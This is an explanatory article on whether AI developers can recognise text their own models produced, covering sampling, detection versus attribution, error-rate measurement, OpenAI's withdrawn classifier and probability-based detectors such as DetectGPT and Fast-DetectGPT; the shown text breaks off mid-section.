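# Can an AI developer recognise what its own model wrote or did?

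## What does a developer have that an outsider lacks?

A large language model is a computer program that continues the text it is given, using patterns it learned from an enormous body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their output reads much like human prose, so teachers, publishers, online platforms and investigators often want to know where a text came from, and most of them have only the text to examine. The developer, the company that trained the model, also has the model itself and usually runs it on computers it controls.

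Despite these advantages, developers have not settled the matter, at least in public. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in 2023. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) found no major provider offering a user-friendly way to attribute a text to its models. Google came closest, with a detector for the watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the word choices) in Gemini's output.

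### From a prompt to a text

A language model works in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". After "My favourite city is", it spreads over dozens of names. Entropy measures this spread, so it is low in the first case and high in the second. Software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

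Whoever runs the model can adjust the draw. The main setting is the temperature, $T$. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the favourites and a high one spreads it out. Two further settings discard unlikely tokens before the draw: top-k keeps only the $k$ most probable, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to $p$. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, a set of test texts for detectors, used a temperature of 0.7, a top-k of 40 and a top-p of 0.9, as a middle course between formulaic and incoherent output.

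The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

These products shrink quickly as a text gets longer, so researchers usually work with their logarithms. If each of 300 tokens had a probability of one half, the whole text would have a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>90</sup>. A developer who reruns a suspected prompt is therefore unlikely to get the same text back, even if the model wrote it.

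Setting the temperature to 0, so that the software always takes the most probable token, does not guarantee that a model will give the same answer each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that an open model from the Qwen family gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times at temperature 0 with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". They differed because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which changes with the number of other requests the server is handling. Once the lab had fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical, though in a test on a smaller model the fix raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. Only the operator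 of the servers, not a customer, can choose to accept that slowdown.

### Three tasks that look like one

"Did our model write this?" combines several questions that need different evidence. The broadest is whether a machine or a person wrote the text, which is called detection. Much of the research, and most of the public argument about students' essays, is about detection.

Attribution means identifying which model produced a text, or even, as *Every Step Counts* (2025) adds, which version of a model. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a choice from a list of candidates that includes human authors. The simplest method picks the model that gives the text the highest probability. This works only if the true source is on the list. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand and Duenyas, 2025) therefore separates two problems. The first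 is to tell two known groups of models apart. The second is to tell a known model from an unknown source, which may be a person or another model. A developer who finds a suspicious text online nearly always has the second problem, and the guarantees that Radvand and Duenyas prove for it hold only if the unknown source's writing is distinguishably different from the model's.

A method that reliably detects machine-written text may still be unable to identify which model wrote it. Different companies' models learn from overlapping data, and some learn from one another's output, so a text may be obviously machine-written and still fit several models. In attribution, unlike detection, a false positive can be a competitor's output as well as human writing. A test that used only human texts for comparison does not measure how often a competitor's output is misattributed.

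Showing that a model carried out an action is a different problem from showing that it wrote a text. Models now run commands, edit files and send messages through software tools. The command to delete a folder is the same whoever types it, so its wording doesn't show who ran it. Even if it is certain that a model wrote a script, that may not be enough, because a person could have run it later. An investigator needs to link a particular run of the model to a particular event.

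### The six advantages

Researchers speak of white-box access when a tester can see the source model's probabilities or internals, and of black-box access when the tester cannot. A developer has white-box access and a good deal besides:

- Exact probabilities. The developer can compute how likely its model was to choose each token of a suspect text, which might reveal a text that follows the model's preferences more closely than a stranger's would.
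- Activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes a text. They might reveal a difference between the model's own writing and other writing that the final probabilities do not show.
- Unlimited samples. Millions of texts from the model, including its unreleased and retired versions, might reveal habits too rare to show up in the few thousand an outsider can afford.
- Records of prompts and outputs. A search might turn up the suspect text itself, together with the account and the time.
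- The training record. The data, and the order in which the model met them, might reveal traces of one particular training run in a text.
- Control over generation. A developer that has planted a watermark, or fixed the random draws so that it can replay them, might reveal the source with far less guesswork.

The exact probabilities are valuable because, as Puccetti points out, detectors of this kind work best when the scoring model resembles the one that wrote the text, and an outsider usually does not know which model that was. The developer at least knows which model it suspects.

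Perrone and Romano distinguish passive detectors, which work from a finished text, from active methods, which need the cooperation of the system that generates it. Watermarks and searches of stored output are active, and the developer has to add the watermark or log the output when the model generates the text. If it has kept the model, it can still compute probabilities and activations, or draw new samples, years later.

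Developers of open-weight models, such as Mistral and DeepSeek, give up part of this advantage. They publish the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer doesn't see the prompts and outputs when others run it, so its usage records cover only its own service. It also loses control over generation, since users can delete the watermarking code. The developer can still compute probabilities and activations, but so can everyone else. If a user fine-tunes the model by training it further on a small amount of data, the developer's copy no longer exactly matches the model that produced the output.

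A developer can still use its training record after publishing a model, as long as it has kept the record. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed for cases where one party releases a model and another privately runs a modified copy. The test relies on the fact that models tend to memorise best the data they were trained on last.

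### How to measure the errors

A detector usually gives each text a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it raises the alarm. Two rates then describe its performance:

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\text{source texts flagged}}{\text{all source texts}}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{other texts flagged}}{\text{all other texts}}$$

Lowering the threshold raises both. A true positive rate on its own is therefore worthless: a detector that flags everything scores 100%.

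The choice of threshold strongly affects how many human texts a detector flags. *Who Writes What* (2025) repeats figures from RAID, a large collection of test texts, for detectors at the natural-looking threshold of 0.5. Among those that score a text by its probabilities under some model, GLTR flagged 99.3% of the human texts, Fast-DetectGPT 23.2% and Binoculars none. A careful tester instead uses texts known to be human and sets the threshold so that only, say, 1% of them score above it. That threshold may still fail on other kinds of text. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set RADAR's threshold this way, and RADAR, a classifier trained on examples, flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words. Fast-DetectGPT still flagged only 1% of human texts that short, but the share of AI texts it caught fell from 72% to 32%.

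Many papers avoid choosing a threshold and report the AUROC instead: the chance that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It equals the average true positive rate over all possible false positive rates $f$:

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{TPR}(f)\,df$$

Hardly anyone wants to use a detector at most of the false positive rates that AUROC covers. Rates up to 1% make up one hundredth of that range, so a detector that caught nothing at those rates and everything at higher ones would still have an AUROC of 0.99. Real detectors are less extreme, but the gap between their AUROC and their performance at low false positive rates is large enough to matter.

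| Detector | Texts it should catch | AUROC | True positive rate at 1% false positives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Machine texts from RAID | 0.874 | 24% | Shill and Nandi |
| Binoculars | Machine texts from RAID | 0.854 | 74% | Shill and Nandi |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Texts a model wrote from a topic | 0.990 | 91.2% | Perrone and Romano |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Human texts a model rewrote | 0.874 | 30.8% | Perrone and Romano |

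RADAR has a slightly higher AUROC than Binoculars, but at a 1% false positive rate it catches a third as many machine texts. This happens when a few human texts score very high, because the threshold has to be above the scores of nearly all human texts, and most machine texts then fall below it. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) likewise found detectors with similar AUROCs, one of which did clearly better at low false positive rates.

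### What counts as reliable

How low a detector's error rate must be for it to be reliable depends on the consequences of a mistake. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) recommends building and testing each detector for one specific use, and finds that false positives remain a major problem across the field.

Accusing a student is one of the uses of a detector where mistakes matter most. *AEyeDE* (2026) calls false positives unacceptable in academic and forensic settings, but reports results at a 1% false positive rate, as most of the field does. Turnitin claimed the same rate for its detector. When Vanderbilt University disabled that detector, its *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) pointed out that the university had submitted 75,000 papers the previous year, so the tool might have wrongly flagged about 750.

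The share of the accused who are innocent also depends on how common cheating is. If a model wrote 1% of those 75,000 papers, a detector that performs as Binoculars did in the table would catch 555 of the 750 machine-written papers and wrongly flag about 742 human-written ones. More than half of the accused would then be innocent. If a model wrote 10% of the papers, about one in nine of the accused would be innocent.

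Adelphi University, in New York State, found that its student Orion Newby had used AI to write an essay. Newsday reported that the university defended Turnitin in court as "reliable, accurate and an important tool" and said the professor had also weighed other factors. In January 2026 a judge called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason", according to Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026), and ordered the university to expunge Newby's record. *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student*, by the law firm LCW, explains that the decision rested partly on procedure, because the same administrator had decided both the case and the appeal. The decision therefore doesn't specify how accurate a detector would have to be.

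A developer that offered a public checking service would need to be even stricter because it would check so many texts. Puccetti notes that a provider with heavy traffic may want fewer than one false positive in a million. At ten million human texts a day, a 1% false positive rate would produce 100,000 false alarms daily, while a rate of one in a million would produce ten. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a tester would need to check roughly three million human texts without a false alarm. Shill and Nandi had 1,440 human documents from RAID and used half of them to set the threshold, so their 1% rate corresponds to about seven documents.

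A developer can tolerate a much higher rate of false positives when it filters training data. If it wants to keep its model's old output out of the next model's training set, each false positive removes one usable document out of billions. It can accept a rate of 5% or more in exchange for catching more of the machine text, unless the errors fall mainly on one kind of writer, such as people writing in a second language, whose work would then disappear from the data.

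When investigating an attack, a developer can use a weak signal to decide which logs to open first, because a false lead wastes a few hours while a missed one may let the attack continue. Naming a model, or the customer behind it, requires much stronger evidence. The false positives that matter at that stage are attacks by other models or by humans, including humans who deliberately imitate a model. Error rates measured on essays and news articles are very weak evidence of how often such attacks would be misattributed.

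## Why did OpenAI withdraw its classifier?

On 31 January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI put a free detector on the web. Users could paste in a text, and the detector rated how likely it was to be AI-written on a five-step scale. OpenAI shut the detector down on 20 July and added a note to the original announcement, citing the detector's "low rate of accuracy".

OpenAI designed the classifier to catch text from any company's models, and used almost nothing in it that only OpenAI had. Its withdrawal is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a developer can't recognise its own model's writing.

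### The warnings at launch

The low accuracy was public from the first day. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the classifier labelled 26% of the AI-written texts in a "challenge set" of English texts as "likely AI-written", and gave the same label to 9% of the human-written ones. OpenAI also listed six limitations:

- The classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and sometimes wrong on longer ones.
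- It sometimes labelled human writing as AI-written with great confidence.
- It did much worse in languages other than English, and was unreliable on computer code.
- It could not judge very predictable text. OpenAI's example was a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it.
- People could edit AI text to get past it. OpenAI could retrain it on successful attacks, but didn't know whether detectors would have the advantage in the long run.
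- On texts very unlike its training data, it was sometimes extremely confident and wrong.

No detector that works from the text alone could tell whether a model wrote out the prime numbers, even with full access to the source model. A better detector might reduce the other five weaknesses.

OpenAI suggested that good classifiers could help against automated misinformation campaigns, academic cheating and chatbots posing as people. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models* noted at the time that OpenAI had not evaluated its own classifier on disinformation campaigns, student essays or chat transcripts. OpenAI had also not tested it on texts that a person and an AI had written together.

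In a case study for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops guidelines for the industry, OpenAI (2024) said it had released the classifier because teachers and others had been asking for a way to detect AI text, and other detectors were circulating without a clear account of their limits. OpenAI hoped that releasing an imperfect tool and stating its limits plainly would put the others in context.

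The case study adds that, besides the feedback about accuracy, OpenAI withdrew the classifier because it was concerned that people were relying on it for consequential decisions despite the warnings. Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI shuts down AI detector due to low accuracy* (2023) recounts that Lama Ahmad, who co-wrote the announcement, had told CNN that "it can be wrong and will be wrong at times". OpenAI concluded that users may ignore the stated limits of such a tool and end up with false confidence. Demand for these tools was strong, and Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) reported that universities had used Turnitin's rival detector on 65 million essays in three months.

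### What a flag was worth

Suppose a college receives 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI. At OpenAI's published rates, the classifier flags 26% of the AI-written essays, which is 52, and 9% of the 800 written by students, which is 72. Only 42% of the 124 flags are correct, so most of the students under suspicion are innocent. The classifier also misses 148 of the AI-written essays.

If $\pi$ is the share of essays that AI wrote, then

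$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{0.26\,\pi}{0.26\,\pi + 0.09\,(1-\pi)}$$

The share of flags that are correct reaches one half only when AI wrote about 26% of the essays. If AI wrote half of them, 74% of the flags are correct, so a flag is still poor grounds for a disciplinary case.

The classifier gave each text a score between 0 and 1, and OpenAI already required more than 0.98 for this top label. The Decoder reported the rates at which texts in the challenge set received each of the five labels. The last column here applies those rates to the same 1,000 essays.

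| Label | Human texts given it | AI texts given it | AI-written share of the essays with this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely to be AI-generated | 5% | 2% | 9% |
| Unlikely | 15% | 10% | 14% |
| Unclear | 50% | 34% | 15% |
| Possibly | 21% | 28% | 25% |
| Likely | 9% | 26% | 42% |

Before running the classifier, a teacher at this college should assume that any given essay has a 20% chance of being AI-written. The most reassuring label lowers that to 9%, and the most damning raises it to 42%. "Unlikely" and "unclear" imply nearly the same probability. The labels therefore carried some information, but hardly enough to act on. These figures also assume that the classifier performs as well on student essays as it did on the challenge set.

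### A detector for everybody's models

To build the classifier, OpenAI started with texts it believed people had written. Some came from the data it used to train its language models. Others were answers people had written to prompts submitted to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI divided each text into a prompt and a response, gave the prompt to a range of language models, and collected their responses. Each human text then had an AI-written counterpart on the same topic, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by learning which topics machines write about. OpenAI then fine-tuned a language model on these pairs to distinguish AI-written text from human-written text.

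The AI texts came from models made by OpenAI and other organisations. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of source models at 34. This breadth makes sense for teachers, because using another company's chatbot to cheat is still cheating. But it means that the classifier only detected AI text and did not attribute it to a particular developer's model.

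It also means that OpenAI didn't use most of its advantages. The design OpenAI described doesn't use the source model's probabilities or activations, or records of past output. OpenAI did have cheap samples from its own models and could draw on its training data for human texts, but an outsider with a budget could also have bought samples and collected human writing, and several were doing so.

The classifier was trained on text from 34 models but still performed poorly on some texts. The Decoder gives its AUROC as 0.97 on the validation set, which usually means examples held back from training, but only 0.66 on the challenge set. OpenAI's previous classifier, evidently the GPT-2 detector described below, fell from 0.95 to 0.43. A score under 0.5 means the classifier tended to rate human texts as more machine-like than machine-written ones. Both classifiers had probably learned features of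 their training texts that didn't hold for other texts or for newer models.

Krishna and colleagues tested the 2023 classifier from outside before it disappeared. They took two-sentence openings from Wikipedia articles and had three language models continue each one for 300 tokens. They also had the models write long answers to questions. For each task they measured how many of the AI texts the classifier caught at a 1% false positive rate:

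| Source model | Wikipedia continuations caught | Long answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 21.6% | 59.2% |
| OPT-13B (Meta) | 11.3% | 33.5% |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 30.0% | 40.5% |

These results are much better than OpenAI's own. Catching 30% at a 1% false positive rate would give the college 60 right flags and 8 wrong ones, so 88% of the flags would be right instead of 42%. But the test was probably easier. Krishna and colleagues set the threshold on exactly the kind of human text they were testing, which a teacher with a mixed set of essays can't do, and the classifier had seen human text from Wikipedia in training. The classifier still missed 70% of GPT-3.5's continuations and nearly 60% of its answers.

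Two competing detectors did worse on the GPT-3.5 continuations. At the same false positive rate, GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 7.1%, and DetectGPT, which scores texts by their probabilities, caught none. At least in this test, OpenAI's classifier was better than some detectors that stayed on the market. "Low accuracy" must therefore mean too low for the decisions people were using the classifier to make.

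The classifier caught more text from OpenAI's two models than from Meta's on both tasks. This might mean that OpenAI's models were better represented in its training, but three models are too few to tell. When Krishna and colleagues used another AI to paraphrase GPT-3.5's text, the heaviest paraphrasing they tried halved detection of its continuations, to 15.6%, but barely changed detection of its long answers, at 38.1%. To counter paraphrasing, they proposed that the developer search its stored outputs. OpenAI's classifier didn't use the company's access in this way.

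### The detector for GPT-2

OpenAI had tried a narrower task in 2019, which was to distinguish the output of GPT-2, an early language model, from web pages like those it had learned from. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the detectors OpenAI built for this while it released GPT-2 in stages over nine months because of worries about misuse. Half the texts were web pages, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

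The team first tried a simple classifier based only on which words and pairs of words a text contained. On text from the largest GPT-2, it was right 93% of the time when the software drew each token from the 40 most probable, and 74% of the time when the software could draw any token.

The team next tried a method that needs the source model. They used GPT-2 to compute the total probability of each text, then classified the text by applying a threshold. When each token had been sampled from the 40 most probable, this was right 83% to 85% of the time, which was worse than counting words. Accuracy fell to 76% when the team fine-tuned the generating model on Amazon reviews but still scored its text with the original model. A threshold on total probability is about the crudest way to use a model's probabilities, so the result doesn't settle how useful they can be.

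OpenAI's best detector was based on RoBERTa, a model Facebook had released that year, which fills in missing words and doesn't write continuous text. Fine-tuned on GPT-2's output, it reached about 95% accuracy, and it was consistently more accurate than a GPT-2 model of equivalent capacity fine-tuned for the same task. Solaiman and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa did better because it can use the words on both sides of a gap, while a model that generates text reads only what came before. At least in this comparison, OpenAI recognised its own model's writing better with a competitor's model than with its own. GROVER's developers, who built a fake-news generator the same year, had concluded the opposite, that the generator itself is the best defence against its own text.

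Detection accuracy depended heavily on how the software drew tokens. A detector trained only on text whose tokens were each drawn from the 40 most probable was right about 99% of the time on other text drawn that way, but did no better than guessing on text the same models produced without that limit. Training on text drawn with varying top-p settings largely solved the problem. A developer knows which settings its own service uses and can train a detector for them.

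OpenAI did not consider 95% high enough for the detector to be used alone. It recommended combining the detector with human judgment, public education and metadata, such as how many accounts share an internet address. It also expected detection to become harder as models grew, which proved right for this type of detector. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested an open-source RoBERTa classifier, trained on GPT-2 output in the same way as OpenAI's, against four models from 2025. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 95% of the human passages as machine-written.

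### The classifier for DALL-E 3

OpenAI also built a classifier to recognise images made by DALL-E 3, its image generator at the time. In early internal tests, the classifier was over 99% accurate on unmodified images and over 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping, resizing and compression, according to the case study for the Partnership on AI.

By May 2024, OpenAI had an image classifier that caught about 98% of DALL-E 3's images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images that no AI had made, according to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The classifier also flagged 5% to 10% of images from other companies' AI models.

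That last figure shows how much harder attribution is than detection. If 200 of 1,000 images come from DALL-E 3 and the other 800 are photographs, the classifier flags 196 images correctly and at most about 4 wrongly, so roughly 98% of its flags are right. If the other 800 come from competing AI models instead, it wrongly flags 40 to 80 of them, and about 71% to 83% of its flags are right. OpenAI published no comparable figure for text.

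The image classifier's success doesn't carry over easily to text. A typical generated image has around a million pixels, and most could change slightly without anyone noticing, which leaves a lot of room for traces of the model. An essay has a few hundred words, and changing one usually changes what a reader sees.

OpenAI also restricted access this time, opening the image classifier only to research laboratories and research-oriented journalism non-profits, which had to apply. The public verification tool it introduced two years later instead looks for signed metadata and a watermark that OpenAI has put into the image, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). If the tool finds neither, the result does not show whether OpenAI's tools made the image. In October 2026 OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in the European Union with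 a watermark. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes a detector available to researchers first.

### OpenAI's reason and other people's

OpenAI said it withdrew its classifier because the tool was inaccurate and people relied on it too much. That reason applied only to this one tool, but others drew broader conclusions about AI detectors, partly encouraged by OpenAI. Later in 2023, OpenAI's advice to teachers answered the question of whether AI detectors work with "In short, no", and added that no released tool had proved reliable. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits that AI Writing Detectors Don't Work* repeated that wording from the news site Ars Technica.

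OpenAI has since partly narrowed the claim. The current version, OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?*, answers "In short, not in our experience" and declines to comment on other developers' tools, but still maintains that detectors cannot accurately identify AI-generated content. It adds that a detector OpenAI tried to train labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. There were also signs that the detector might be harder on students who had learned English as a second language or whose writing is formulaic or concise.

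Some of the explanations outsiders offered in 2023 don't hold up. Inquirer Technology attributed the difficulty to the complexity of language models, which even their makers don't fully understand. But a detector can work without anyone understanding how a model produces its text, as long as the text differs from human writing in some consistent way. OpenAI's team had reached 93% accuracy on some of GPT-2's output by counting words.

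Later results count against the broadest inference, that reliable detection is impossible. Jabarian and Imas also tested commercial detectors on the 2025 models. Pangram, the best of them, flagged none of the 1,992 human passages at a threshold of 0.5 and missed 1% to 3% of the AI passages, depending on the model. Its true false positive rate could still be about 0.15%, and the human passages came from public datasets, so they may be easier to classify than the essays a teacher receives. Even so, an outside company with none of OpenAI's access did far better in 2025 than OpenAI's classifier had in 2023. OpenAI could probably have built something as good by then.

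OpenAI's priorities may better explain why it hasn't released another general text detector. In an August 2024 update, OpenAI said it had put images, audio and video first because people widely considered them riskier, though it was still researching text. The withdrawal is also weak evidence of what OpenAI does in private. OpenAI mainly hoped its image classifier would help it learn how people misuse its images and improve its safeguards, and it could use a text detector for the same purpose without sharing the results with teachers.

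## Do the model's own probabilities give its text away?

OpenAI's withdrawn classifier didn't use the source model's probabilities. A detector that does use them needs no training examples. It runs the suspect text through the model once to get the probability of each token, then checks whether the text as a whole is more probable than it should be. The model doesn't have to write anything.

Using a model's own probabilities to recognise its text works very well for older models that only continue a text, but less well for current chat models, partly because the developer has the text but not the prompt. The developer then has a modest advantage over an outsider who uses a well-chosen surrogate model (another model that stands in for the source).

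### How probable should a text be?

Almost any language model gives a high probability to a nursery rhyme or a standard contract clause and a low probability to a list of Icelandic surnames, whoever wrote them. In 2019, OpenAI tried a simple threshold on total probability to detect GPT-2's text, which didn't account for these differences. Later methods differ mainly in how they estimate what probability to expect for a given text.

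*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) replaced each token's probability with its rank among the model's candidates for that position. The tool colours a word green if it was among the model's ten most probable choices, yellow if it was in the top 100, red if it was in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. Machine text comes out mostly green and yellow. When GPT-2 did the ranking, words from outside the top 100 were about 2.4 times as common in human text as in machine text. A simple classifier using the four colours reached an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.71 for one using average probability. The colours also helped 35 students tell real texts from generated ones, raising their accuracy from 54% to 72%.

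GLTR did not strictly test source-model access, because it scored text with the smallest version of GPT-2, while most of the machine texts came from the largest. A word's rank is also not evidence of who wrote the text when the context makes the word obvious. For example, "Paris" has a rank of 1 after "The capital of France is", whether a person or a model wrote it.

DetectGPT deals with this by comparing a text with slightly altered copies of itself. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, used a second model, T5, to blank out about 15% of the words, two at a time, and fill the gaps with plausible alternatives. They did this 100 times for each text and computed

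$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \log p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

where $x$ is the original, the $\tilde{x}_i$ are the rewritten versions and $p$ is the source model's probability. The rewrites share the original's topic and difficulty, so those largely cancel out. A model's own text tends to sit near a local peak of its probability, where almost any change makes the text less probable. Changes to a human text can move the probability either way, so $d$ stays closer to zero. On news articles from five models, DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.97, against 0.83 for average log-probability.

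Scoring 100 rewrites of every text is slow. The same comparison takes a single pass in the method that Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, introduced. At each position the model has already given a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so the detector can calculate the log-probability that a random draw would have had on average, and how much it would have varied. The score is

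$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

where $\tilde{\mu}$ is the expected log-probability, added up over all positions, and $\tilde{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of that sum. This made detection about 340 times faster. It also raised the average AUROC over five source models from 0.955 to 0.989.

### A five-token example

Suppose a model has only a few candidate tokens at each of five positions. Base-2 logarithms keep the arithmetic simple because the logarithm of 1/2 is −1, of 1/4 is −2, of 1/8 is −3 and of 1/16 is −4. The score is the same in any base. Text A has the most likely token at every position. Text B has a less likely token at the first and third positions. The candidates here stay the same for both texts, though in a real case they would change once the texts diverged.

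| Position | The model's candidates | Expected log-probability | Variance | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one at 1/2, two at 1/4 | −1.5 | 0.25 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | one at 1/2, two at 1/4 | −1.5 | 0.25 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | one at 1/2, eight at 1/16 | −2.5 | 2.25 | −1 | −4 |
| 4 | one at 1/2, two at 1/4 | −1.5 | 0.25 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | one at 1/2, four at 1/8 | −2.0 | 1.00 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | −9.0 | 4.00 | −5 | −9 |

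At position 3, for instance, a random draw is equally likely to score −1 or −4, so its expected log-probability is −2.5. Each outcome is 1.5 away from that, so the variance is 1.5², or 2.25. The variances add up to 4, so the standard deviation of the total is 2. Text A scores (−5 + 9) / 2 = 2, and text B scores (−9 + 9) / 2 = 0.

Five tokens are too few to tell, since a plain random draw would produce text A one time in 32. Longer texts can give stronger evidence. If every five tokens exceeded their expected total by 1, the score would be 0.5 after five tokens and 5 after five hundred, because the excess grows in proportion to the length and the standard deviation only with its square root. But if the model is nearly certain of every token, as with OpenAI's list of prime numbers, the actual and expected values are almost the same and a longer text doesn't help.

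The model's own text doesn't always score above zero. If the software draws each token directly from the model's probabilities, at temperature 1 and with no top-k or top-p limit, the text's log-probability on average equals the expected one, so its average score is 0. Bao and colleagues found scores of around 3 for machine texts and close to 0 for human ones, which suggests that the software was favouring probable tokens. If the software doesn't favour them, this score can separate the two groups only if human texts fall below zero.

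### Source model or surrogate: the older models

Mitchell and colleagues tried every pairing of three models as writer and scorer, and DetectGPT worked best when the same model did both. Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.989 with the source model and 0.968 with surrogates. Including GPT-Neo narrows this gap, because it was both one of the five source models and the surrogate that scored the texts. Without it, the averages are 0.987 and 0.960. Most of the other source models were also trained on the same large collection of text as the surrogates. On news articles by Llama 2 13B, which was trained on different data, Bao and colleagues measured 0.935 with the source model and 0.697 with surrogates.

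A small model can be a better surrogate than a large one. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) used 23 models to score text from 15 others, following DetectGPT's method of comparing each text with rewrites of it. The best fully trained surrogate was OPT-125M, one of Meta's smallest models. Its AUROC was on average only 0.07 below the source models' AUROC on their own text. On ChatGPT's text it scored 0.81, while OPT-6.7B, over fifty times its size, scored 0.58. Some half-trained models came within 0.05 of the source models, and beat them in a few cases.

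Mireshghallah and colleagues' explanation is that a large model fits human writing well and gives it a high probability, so it scores text from smaller models no higher than human text, and sometimes lower. A small model gives higher scores to machine text than to human text, whichever model wrote it, for almost any model of its own size or larger. An outsider with a small surrogate therefore needed to know very little about the source model, though the surrogate usually detected the text slightly less well than the source model did.

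DetectGPT looked much weaker at a low false positive rate. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, where models continued Wikipedia articles, it caught 70.3% of GPT-2's texts at a 1% false positive rate, but only 14.3% of those from the larger OPT-13B. Later tests suggest that much of the problem lay in DetectGPT's method rather than in the larger model's probabilities. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when OPT-13B scored its own text, DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.851 and Fast-DetectGPT one of 0.982.

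Guo and colleagues went further by ignoring most of each text. Phrases such as "we propose an efficient framework" are probable under nearly any model and common in human writing too, so including them makes the two harder to tell apart. In a test on news articles, they took the 15% of tokens in each text to which the scoring model assigned the lowest probability. In this group, Llama 3 8B's tokens were on average 9.7 times as probable as the human writers'. Among the remaining tokens, the ratio was 1.4. Their best detector, Uncertainty++, computes a score like Fast-DetectGPT's from only the least probable tokens and adds a measure of entropy at the same positions.

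Their headline figures for source-model and surrogate scoring come from different datasets, but both cover news articles by the same eleven models. On those, the averages are:

| Method | AUROC with a surrogate (GPT-J) | AUROC with the source model |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.596 | 0.788 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.768 | 0.971 |
| Uncertainty++ | 0.893 | 0.989 |

All three methods score higher with the source model than with the surrogate. The two weaker methods gain the most, while the best gains about 0.10. The choice of method also matters less with the source model, where Fast-DetectGPT trails Uncertainty++ by less than 0.02, compared with 0.125 with the surrogate.

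These are close to the best published results for probabilities alone, but the methods still miss some machine-written text. At a 1% false positive rate, with the source model doing the scoring, Uncertainty++ caught 83.5% of the machine-written news articles and Fast-DetectGPT caught 69%. Each dataset had only 150 human texts, so a 1% rate means that one or two of them were wrongly flagged. The source models, which ranged from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, were mostly base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. They were given the first 30 tokens of a human text to continue, and hardly anyone uses a language model that way now.

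### Scoring a chat model against its base

A chat model starts as a base model and is then trained further to follow instructions and produce answers people like. This training moves its probabilities away from those of ordinary human writing, which could make its text easier to recognise. Results from 2023 suggested that it did. With the same surrogates, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.870 on text from GPT-3, a base model, and 0.962 on text from ChatGPT. Bao and colleagues suspected that chat training had pushed the model towards high-probability tokens. GPT-4's text was harder to detect than ChatGPT's, with an AUROC of 0.906.

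The most informative recent test is by Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*. They asked current chat models to write about 150 words, for example by continuing a news article, telling a story or answering a question, and hid the instructions from the detectors. The surrogates were the base and chat versions of Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model. In the source-model test, four of the chat models scored their own text.

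Several of the methods they compared use two models at once. Two-model scoring keeps Fast-DetectGPT's formula but changes the expected value:

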